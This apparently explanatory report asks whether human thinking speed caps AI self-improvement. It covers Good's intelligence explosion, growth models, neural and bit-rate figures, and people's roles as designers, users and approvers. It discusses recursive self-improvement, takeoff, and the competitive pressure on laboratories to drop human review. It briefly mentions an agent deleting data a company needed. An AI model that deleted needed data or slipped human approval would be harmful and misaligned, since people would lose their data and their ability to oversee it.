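# Does human thinking speed limit how fast machines can improve, or can an intelligence explosion escape it?

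## The question, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence. Designing machines is such work, so if AI systems become good at it, each generation could help design the next, and progress could become self-reinforcing. The British statistician I. J. Good called this prospect an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and researchers still disagree about whether it can happen and how fast it would go. Much of the disagreement is about the people who decide what to build and check the results. They think no faster than they did in 1965, so machines may be able to improve only as fast as people can do this work.

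At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a researcher chooses an experiment, such as testing whether a change to the training code makes a small model learn faster. Claude writes the program, runs it, looks at the timings and tries again. People then judge the result and review the code, which an automated Claude reviewer also reads. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides the work in a similar way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) doing well-defined research jobs while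 people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

At the moment, people seem to set much of the pace of such a process. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck (the slow or scarce input that sets the pace of a whole process) and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. But the company also describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors and the pace depends on the supply of computing power, with people mostly overseeing and verifying. The two sides disagree about whether research can move from the present situation to that future.

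### Good's inference and the claim against it

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good declined to guess how the later machines would work, since other machines would have designed them.

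In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord reprints most of this passage and points out that the design process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual task, as Good's definition requires, also beats them at designing machines, but it does not follow that its successor can improve on it by as much again, or that each round takes less time than the last. Philosophers have since rebuilt the argument premise by premise to test those steps. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date, but this does not affect his inference, which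 concerns what happens once such a machine exists.

The opposing claim, the human speed limit, is that machines cannot change faster than human thought and action allow. People design the machines, work with them and approve each step, and brain chemistry limits how fast people think.

### The terms

The rate of machine change is how much machine capability improves per unit of calendar time. Researchers try to measure it with test scores. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index of general capability, and finds that the score began to climb about 90% faster in April 2024. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made a similar measurement inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

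Any such rate depends on the scale, so calling machine change "accelerating" means little unless you name the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so each fixed gain in points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. If you plot the odds instead of the points, the same progress is exponential.

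A feedback loop is a process whose output affects its own input. Positive feedback amplifies change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Negative feedback reduces change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Each trip round a loop takes time. Ord calculates that with 30 metres between microphone and speaker, the volume would step up about every tenth of a second. In AI research, one trip can take months or years.

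Positive feedback does not guarantee runaway growth, since each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for runaway growth where a small gain in AI's research ability yields enough extra research to outweigh that growing difficulty. The threshold depends on the whole system, including human researchers and laboratories, so it does not correspond to any particular level of machine intelligence.

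Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then do the next round of improving. It can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of work done by AI does not by itself show that this is happening. Ord uses the term very widely, including for cases where people do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and even cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

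Others reserve the term for the far end of that range. The definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), requires AI systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Anthropic likewise means a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It has in Ord's wide sense, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the road from human-level to superhuman AI, also treats weak loops of this kind as arguably under way. Anthropic, using the strict sense, wrote "We are not there yet". The wide sense is more useful for a question about human speed because it leaves open how much people still do. Companies can report that amount, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the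 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure of how much AI research AI itself performs.

Takeoff is the period, short or long, in which machine capability rises from about human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. A takeoff could in principle happen without an explosion, if human researchers with ever larger computers brought it about over decades. An explosion could also begin and then stall before machines got far past people.

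Serial speed is how fast one line of thought or work proceeds, as opposed to how many lines run side by side. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes what a tenfold AI speedup would mean for a researcher (Cotra 2026). The researcher would read, think and type ten times faster, and would live through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. That is worth more than a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and many steps in research cannot start until an earlier one has finished.

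Much of the available data concerns parallel work instead. OpenAI reports in *the work now within reach* that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. That figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much sooner any one experiment finishes. Good also distinguished speed from parallel work. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but in another of the remarks collected by organism.earth, he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

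### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If A stands for some measure of machine capability, the growth is exponential when the rate of increase is proportional to A itself:

dA/dt = kA

Here k is a constant, and each doubling takes ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k, however large A has become. Economists generalize the equation by raising A to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

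Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares the two kinds of growth when both start with a doubling time of two years.

| Doubling | Capability afterwards | Exponential: time for this doubling | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic (r = 2): time for this doubling | Hyperbolic (r = 2): total time |
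|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4× | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 8× | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 16× | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 32× | 2 years | 10 years | 6 weeks | 3.875 years |
| 10th | 1,024× | 2 years | 20 years | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |

The hyperbolic total never passes four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. A power slightly above 1 also gives a finite total, but a longer one. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after roughly 30 years.

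The halving sequence comes from a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. As Ord retells it, computing speeds had been doubling at a steady pace under human engineers. If AI takes over their work, then once computers run twice as fast, the digital engineers also work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes half the time. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later refined the equations. The model leaves out, among other things, the ever greater labor and capital that chip progress has needed and the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips.

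Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth ever reaching infinity. Suppose successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, with the nth taking 2/n years. Those times add up without limit, so the curve eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord argues that growth of this general sort, faster than exponential but never infinite, is the more realistic possibility because of the generation time, which is the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. A doubling time can shrink because each trip adds more or because each trip takes less time. But only a finite number of trips fit before any given date unless their length shrinks towards zero. Since each trip adds a finite amount, a loop with a minimum length can't reach infinity by any given date.

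If every round of improvement includes a human step of fixed length, such as a review that takes people a week, no round can be shorter than that step, and growth cannot stay hyperbolic. Growth could still be extremely fast, and could still amount to an intelligence explosion, because each round might bring a larger gain than the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. A hyperbola can fit real progress well for a while and then stop fitting, just as an exponential fits a population's growth only until it runs short of room. He sketches a path in several phases, starting with exponential growth driven by human researchers. AI then takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speeds, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it flattens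 out at some high level. Defenders of the human speed limit would have to deny the second phase or hold that it ends early. *From AGI to ASI* gives reasons for doubt that do not depend on slow human brains: good evaluation methods may not scale up fast enough, and physical work such as chip manufacture is hard to speed up.

### Three questions about speed

Arguments about the pace of AI often fail to distinguish how fast machines can compute, how fast people and machines can improve the machines, and how fast the world changes as a result. Computing speed is the easiest to establish but the least useful for answering the question. A faster chip finishes a given program sooner but doesn't improve the program. Someone or something still has to think of an improvement, try it and find out whether it worked.

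Change in the wider world can lag far behind improvement in the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), so the factory precedent may overstate the delay for AI. But some delays have little to do with technology. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

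This report, like the dispute over the human speed limit, is mainly about how fast machines improve. Computing speed matters as one input to research, and social change matters where people's reactions affect that research, for instance through money, laws or fear. An AI company could escape the limit while courts, hospitals and factories kept changing at their usual pace, so slow change in the economy would be poor evidence that the limit holds inside the company.

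## How fast people think, compared with machines

Thinking consists of physical steps, and each step takes time. When a nerve cell (neuron) fires, an electrical pulse runs along its fibre to a synapse, the junction with the next cell. There the pulse releases a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to the next cell. If enough signals reach that cell close together in time, it fires too.

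In an experiment on eye movements, people who had to tell pictures of animals from other pictures began to respond with their eyes after about 120 milliseconds. According to *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain*, this leaves each brain region on the route only 10 to 20 milliseconds to process the signal and pass it on, enough time for each neuron to fire one pulse or very few. Transmitter release, binding and the signal's travel along the fibre all have to fit into that time.

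Large brains do not seem to run slower than small ones, even though longer fibres should mean longer delays. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume yet have rhythms of similar frequency. One explanation is that a few thick, fast fibres make up for the distance.

Most neurons also fire rarely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister put the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few pulses per second. The cells that carry signals from the eye can average about 50 per second when strongly stimulated.

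Lasting memory depends on much slower chemistry. On the standard account, a synapse changes strength when the cells on its two sides fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) describes what follows. Genes switch on within minutes, and in one experiment on cultured cells the activity of one gene rose tenfold in five minutes. Copies of the genes' instructions then travel from the cell's nucleus to its synapses at 0.1 to 1 micrometre per minute, so even the shortest trip, about 15 micrometres, takes 15 minutes to two and a half hours. Strengthening that lasts beyond a few hours requires new proteins, and new contact points often grow over days. Cook doubts that synapses hold all of a lifelong memory, partly because animals can link events that happen hours apart. But a person can use a new fact seconds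 after hearing it, so this chemistry limits how fast people become experts more than how fast they think.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured the speed of thought by its results. They asked how many different things a person could do in the next second, and expressed the answer in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, the calculation is:

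2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typed English carries only about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. Small differences in how hard or exactly when a finger strikes a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

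Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. A record holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The table shows this and other rates from their survey.

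| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (1,467 in five minutes) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps flashes | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 11.8 |
| Following spoken English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards (12.74 seconds) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (average over 17 languages) | 39 |
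| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

"Ten" is therefore a round number for a range that runs from about 5 to 50. Some of the higher figures are probably too high. The speech figure, for instance, includes much of the redundancy that the typing figure removes. Earlier estimates of a related quantity, the capacity of conscious awareness, are similar or somewhat higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites one of about 40 bits per second, and *The restless brain* cites 100 or less.

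The senses take in far more information than a person puts out. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones can transmit 1.6 billion, about 100 million times human output. Estimates for the later stages of vision vary widely. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, while *The restless brain* gives one million. By either estimate, the brain discards nearly all of this information before a person acts on it.

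### What the critics answered

Meister said in an interview for The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that he expected people to blame the typist's fingers for the slow rate. He replied that people perceive at about the same rate as they move, as the cube players show, so neither the fingers nor the voice can be a tight bottleneck.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most neurons in the central nervous system. A person who trips and recovers makes many fast corrections without deciding on any of them. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

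In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics does a similar calculation for the body. Paradromics makes brain–computer interfaces, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Angle takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and records them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes about 465 bits per second. But this treats every position as equally likely, even though an arm's current position largely determines where it can be a tenth of a second later. It also counts movements that make no difference to the task, which Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude.

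These objections matter for the study of the brain, but less for the human speed limit, because designing a machine or judging an experiment is deliberate work, and the critics largely agree with the authors about deliberate work.

A more serious problem is that bits per second do not measure how much thinking goes into a decision. A manager who decides whether to stop a training run produces one bit, perhaps after a week of thought. Angle makes the same point with Hamlet, who spends a soliloquy on a choice between two options. A few bits can also have large effects, since, as Jiang notes, a short sentence can draw on everything the speaker and listener already share. So the estimate measures how fast people can take in information and give instructions, but not how long they need to design something.

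### Machine speeds and the million-fold mind

In 1965 Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. They took about twenty years longer, and ordinary processors now run at a few billion cycles per second. Good gave the machine a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, which implies a brain running at about a thousand pulses per second. But an average cortical neuron fires only a few times per second, so a billion pulses per second is several hundred million times faster.

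The standard example is a computer that runs a human-like mind a million times faster than a brain does. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this mind would experience a year in about 31 seconds of real time and a forty-year career in 21 minutes. If a person paused for one second before answering its question, the wait would feel like eleven and a half days.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the same ratio in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoners would talk their way out within a few years of their own time. He also guessed that such a fast mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time. Vinge doubted that speed alone would make the mind more intelligent.

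Existing AI systems are nowhere near a million times faster than people at intellectual work, even though their chips cycle more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A language model that writes 50 words a second, a plausible speed for a commercial system, is 25 times faster than an expert typist, who needs half a second per word. If the model's chips run at two billion cycles per second, they go through 40 million cycles for each word. An average cortical neuron fires once or twice in the time the typist needs for one word.

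The advantage shrinks this much because a large model has to calculate with billions of stored numbers for each word, and it normally has to finish one word, or piece of a word, before it can begin the next. A model that works through a problem in 3,000 words before it answers would need a minute at this speed. The brain makes up for its slow pulses by having billions of neurons work at once. Good based his case for an "ultraparallel" machine on this, estimating that the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. But he allowed that a machine might need fewer operations than the brain, since electronic parts are more reliable than neurons.

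A factor of 25 is still large, and it puts the human at a disadvantage in any conversation with the model. At 50 words a second, the model writes six to nine times faster than people read. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work shared between people and AI agents, treats the two directions of communication separately, with human speed as the limit in both. People can tell an agent things only as fast as they can speak or type, and speech tops out near 20 bits per second. They can take in what the agent tells them only as fast as they can read, listen or look.

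Writing also takes up only part of the time a task requires. A research agent has to run programs and wait for results, and it may try approaches that fail. In the debugging case at Anthropic, Claude was roughly ten times faster than a person working eight-hour days would have been.

### Does slow chemistry make thought slow?

Parts of the brain that each need 10 to 20 milliseconds can together recognize an animal in about an eighth of a second, because a great many of them work on the picture at the same time. The eye-movement experiment is therefore a reason to be careful with the usual argument for a human speed limit, which infers slow thought from slow brain chemistry.

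Zheng and Meister also reject the idea that people are slow because neurons are poor at carrying information. Each pulse carries about 2 bits, so a cortical neuron firing at its usual rate transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and the brain has around 100 billion neurons. Simple decisions don't seem to need many of them. A realistic simulation of a decision-making circuit used only 2,000, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

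Human thinking speed seems to be limited because deliberate thought handles one item at a time. When two tasks compete, people finish dealing with the first before they can respond to the second. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage.

Nobody knows why the brain works like this. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest nervous systems steered a single body towards food, and a body can go in only one direction at a time. According to Jiang, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles determine the brain's speed, because the proteins that make them contract are much the same in all mammals and the brain has to match their timing. If he is right, chemistry does limit the speed of thought, but partly through its effect on muscle.

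Chemistry, the usual explanation for why people think slowly, is therefore incomplete. It sets how long each step in the brain takes, but the brain's one-at-a-time arrangement determines how many lines of thought can move forward together. A brain with faster chemistry would think faster, and one that could follow a hundred lines of thought at once might too. The people who now design machines have neither kind of brain, so the premise that people think slowly still holds.

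### Can people get faster?

Tools already let people do more without thinking any faster. Good expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, people and computers working closely together would do the best intellectual work. The computer would calculate quickly and accurately, and the person would supply imagination. He quoted the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who in 1946 had imagined the computer as a mathematician's "rough paper".

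Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better software for working in groups, and direct links between brains and computers. Most of these would let a person do more in an hour, but the person would still have to choose what to ask and understand the answer.

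A direct link between brain and computer might not remove that delay. Elon Musk has said that removing it is the purpose of his company Neuralink, because people have a "bandwidth problem" and their fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through such a link, and that a telephone would work just as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

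Today's brain-computer interfaces are slower than healthy hands and voices. Zheng and Meister cite one that turns imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes attempted speech at 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 to 6 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain interface. These devices can be valuable to people who can't move or speak, but they don't make healthy users faster.

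Jiang is less categorical than Zador. Better interfaces could correct errors, predict the word a user wants and cut out wasted movement, which would raise the rate somewhat. People may also have a faster inner stream of plans that existing experiments cannot detect because they measure behaviour. But an interface that reads more of the brain also picks up words the user has considered and rejected. The user still has to confirm which words they mean, at the usual speed of thought. Jiang therefore expects large increases in the number of electrodes to bring ever smaller gains.

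An emulated brain would be a more radical change: software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Since electronics would replace the brain's chemistry, its speed would depend on the computer. Good guessed in 1965 that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second. On that figure, a computer of the same capacity could run the emulation at human speed, and running it a million times faster would take up to 10^23 operations per second. The computer's parts would also have to exchange results a million times faster than neurons do, because each moment of brain activity must be calculated before the next can begin.

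If fast emulations of human brains existed, human thought would no longer be limited to the speed of brain chemistry, and an emulated engineer could review a machine's design in seconds. Biological people checking the engineer's work would still need as long as they do now.

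## The argument that people set the pace of machine change

No standard text sets out the case for a human speed limit from beginning to end. Parts of it appear in a 1998 exchange of comments on Vinge's idea of a technological singularity, in an essay that defends the intelligence explosion, and in recent work on how people take up new technology. Together they give a short argument:

1. Machines improve only through steps that need people.
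2. Each such step takes at least a certain amount of time, because people can think and act only so fast.
3. So machines can improve only so fast.

Suppose each new version of an AI system needs a person to choose its design, and the choice takes at least a week. One line of development can then produce at most 52 versions a year, however fast its computers are.

Most people accept that human steps take time, but they disagree about whether machines need people in order to improve and, if so, whether people therefore set the pace. The answer depends on whether people design the machines, work with them as partners and users, or approve what the machines have done. A machine that could replace its designers might still have to wait for people to approve its work.

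### People as designers

If people have all the ideas for better machines, machines cannot improve faster than people can think of those ideas and work them out. In the 1998 exchange, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko gave the example of programmers who can already imitate the intelligence of a small insect. If their computers have a million times the speed and memory forty years later, he wrote, all they will have is "a lot of very fast insects". For anything cleverer they would need better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or from automated evolution, in which a program varies a design, tests the variants and keeps the best. Evolution also has delays, because nobody can quickly test thousands of variants of a control system on a spaceship, or safely test them on a nuclear power plant.

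Chislenko underestimated what bigger computers can do. Companies have made AI systems much more capable partly by training similar designs with far more data and computing power, so hardware has brought new abilities as well as speed. But people first had to find designs that improve this way. Chislenko also expected periods of growth too fast for unaided people to follow, so he didn't think human slowness would hold everything back.

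*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) gives the clearest statement of the limit on design, though both researchers expect machines to escape it. It describes a machine with broad, humanlike abilities that is only clever enough to do household chores. This machine could not do AI research, so progress would go on as usual, and "the depth and speed at which humans can think" would still be the bottleneck. The limit would end once a machine could do the work of an AI researcher. Human experts take decades to train, and each generation has to start again, but a laboratory could copy one machine that had become a world expert into a whole community of experts as soon as there were enough computers to run the copies.

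On this view, the argument's first premise is true for now but will become false. Some writers doubt that it is quite true even now. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding discusses an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips with computers, and faster chips make those computers better at designing the next ones, so the software does more and more of the engineers' work, as well as calculations that no person could do. Naam used the example to argue against an explosion, since Intel's growth slowed despite this feedback loop. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly began to improve software, shortages of chips and energy would soon hold them back.

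If Vinding is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but human thinking speed is also less likely to be what limits machine improvement. Machines would change slowly because chips and energy are scarce, and faster human thinking would make little difference.

A group led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has tested how much of the design work machines can already do. In the test, which he described in a keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), the group gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research question in machine learning. Human researchers have already answered the question in a paper they have not yet made public, so the agents can't look up the answer. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, judge the agents' work. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,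 the agents could build the software for their experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and abandoning an approach that had failed.

Those are some of the most important parts of design. But the experiment tested models from mid-2026, and Narayanan does not base his argument on it, because he thinks AI companies may soon overcome these weaknesses. The blogger theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology*, saying that nobody has given a good reason why AI could not fill any human role, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to record themselves doing the work and then train a model on the recordings. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says machines will never do a given job, but it is weaker as a prediction, because recordings help most with work that people do often and can easily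 judge. A laboratory rarely decides to abandon a whole line of research, and it may not know for years whether it was right.

### People as partners and users

The philosopher Max More put forward a different version of the limit in the 1998 exchange. He argued that minds no cleverer than people but much faster would still need money and the cooperation of slower minds. They would also have to run experiments and wait for the results, and work at the pace of the companies and other organizations around them. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring swift improvements, but More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", without the sudden break with the past that Vinge had predicted.

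More's fast minds have to wait for people and for physical processes, but only the wait for people is a human speed limit. They could avoid much of that wait by working with each other, for example by asking another fast mind for a second opinion. People could still slow them down if they controlled the money, computers and laboratories, but that limit would come from ownership, and owners can hand over control. A company that gave its agents a research budget and computing power would remove the need for many of the conversations More had in mind.

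Waiting for experiments is harder to avoid. Loosemore and Goertzel gave the example of a silicon crystal, which takes time to grow however clever the scientist is. But they thought a cleverer scientist might get the same information from a much smaller, faster experiment. They also pointed out that research laboratories complained about the shortage and cost of good scientists, not about nature being too slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time.

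Scientists and equipment can both be scarce at once, because a laboratory with a fixed budget will tend to spend on each until an extra dollar on either does about the same amount of good. The complaints have also changed since 2011. Anthropic's researchers now have more ideas than they can pursue, so a laboratory like theirs has less to gain from more ideas than from faster ways of testing them.

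Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed argument about people as users. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three stages, each with its own speed limits. People invent new AI methods, develop products, and decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades. A review in Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and convincing law firms to use the tool is the last stage.

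The last stage is slow because organizations have to change, which is also why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. At first their owners only replaced the steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained, hired and fired workers. According to the publisher Tim O'Reilly's summary of their interview, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organizations can find new business models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the pace of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI itself, will determine how fast society changes.

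All this is mainly about change in the wider world. It bears on the rate of machine change only if slow users also slow the improvement of the machines. Narayanan gives a reason why they might in slides on the World Bank's website. He argues that AI companies have already used most of what they can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. It can learn only from the work people give it, and people take time to trust it with new work. Even when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but they could put more cars on the roads only as the cars became safer.

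It is doubtful how far this applies to AI research. A self-driving car has to encounter rare and dangerous situations in traffic, whereas an AI system can practise programming on a computer that runs the program and checks the answer. AI companies also use their own systems for research, so they can collect experience without waiting for law firms or hospitals to become customers. Slow adoption is therefore likely to hold back the abilities that matter most outside the laboratory, such as handling a patient or a client, while AI systems may get better at improving AI without much help from the public.

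Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without giving up their main claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many limits on the power of AI lie, and should lie, outside the AI systems, even if those systems improve themselves.

### People as approvers

Even if machines did all the designing, people might insist on checking the result, and machines could then change only as fast as people could check. The economist Christian Catalini, whose work MIT Sloan describes, compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first is falling fast, but the second barely falls, because checking takes human time and brains don't get faster. Machines therefore do more and more work that nobody has had time to check.

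Something like this has happened in software. In his keynote, Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing the code and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even instant coding would leave the other two thirds, which he says AI has not shortened. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) partly disagrees. He says AI also helps him decide and verify, but the value of his work still depends on how deeply he understands the problem and what the agents are building.

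Narayanan made this a general prediction in a September 2026 note about a chart from Anthropic, which showed how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the "interstitial tasks", the essential but hard-to-formalize work between tasks. An example might be noticing that two successful experiments contradict each other and that the team should change its plan. Narayanan concludes that "there will still be a human bottleneck" even if AI does every task that people can specify.

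The prediction is hard to test, since any work that machines take over stops counting as interstitial. It also leaves open how long the remaining work takes. People will slow progress severely if they need a month in every round of improvement to connect the tasks, but hardly at all if they need an hour. The note gives no reason to expect that they will need a month.

Approval also differs from design because a company can end it at any time by no longer having people read the code, whereas it can't replace its designers until machines can design. Approval therefore holds machine improvement to human speed only as long as companies choose to keep it or governments require it. Narayanan wants them to keep it because he thinks people need this involvement to stay in control of AI.

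Companies have a reason to stop waiting for human decisions. If two laboratories have equally good machines and one of them waits a week for every human decision, the other will get ahead. Loosemore and Goertzel expected the same pressure between countries, with governments doing all they could to build the most advanced machines before a rival did. But a company that removes a useful check also has to deal with the mistakes that follow. According to Narayanan's keynote, some companies that rushed to automate their business processes ran into unexpected costs and legal liabilities, for instance when an agent deleted data the company needed. His group has measured how reliable AI agents are, including whether they give the same result each time and whether they can detect their own failures. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but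 reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

So competing companies remove a human step once the machine's mistakes cost them less than the person's delay. To do that, they also need another way to tell good results from bad. Salvaggio cites a technical paper that treats every loop of self-improvement as a bet that some signal can replace human judgment. If the aim is to make a program run faster, the signal is its running time. Nobody has an equally good signal for whether a research team is working on the right problem.

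### Small steps and large steps

If every round of improvement needs a person for at least a month, that limits the number of rounds but not how much each one improves the machine. Twelve rounds in a year would make a machine about 1.8 times as good if each made it 5% better, but 4,096 times as good if each made it twice as good. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a single round can bring only a limited improvement.

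The history of computers gives reason to doubt that premise. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. The largest processors now have more than 100 billion, over 40 million times as many, although engineers think no faster than they did in 1971. Each human step now achieves much more. Engineers once drew a chip's circuits by hand, but now they describe what a part should do and let software place millions of transistors. Narayanan counts many waves of new programming tools since machine code, each of which made programmers nearly ten times as productive.

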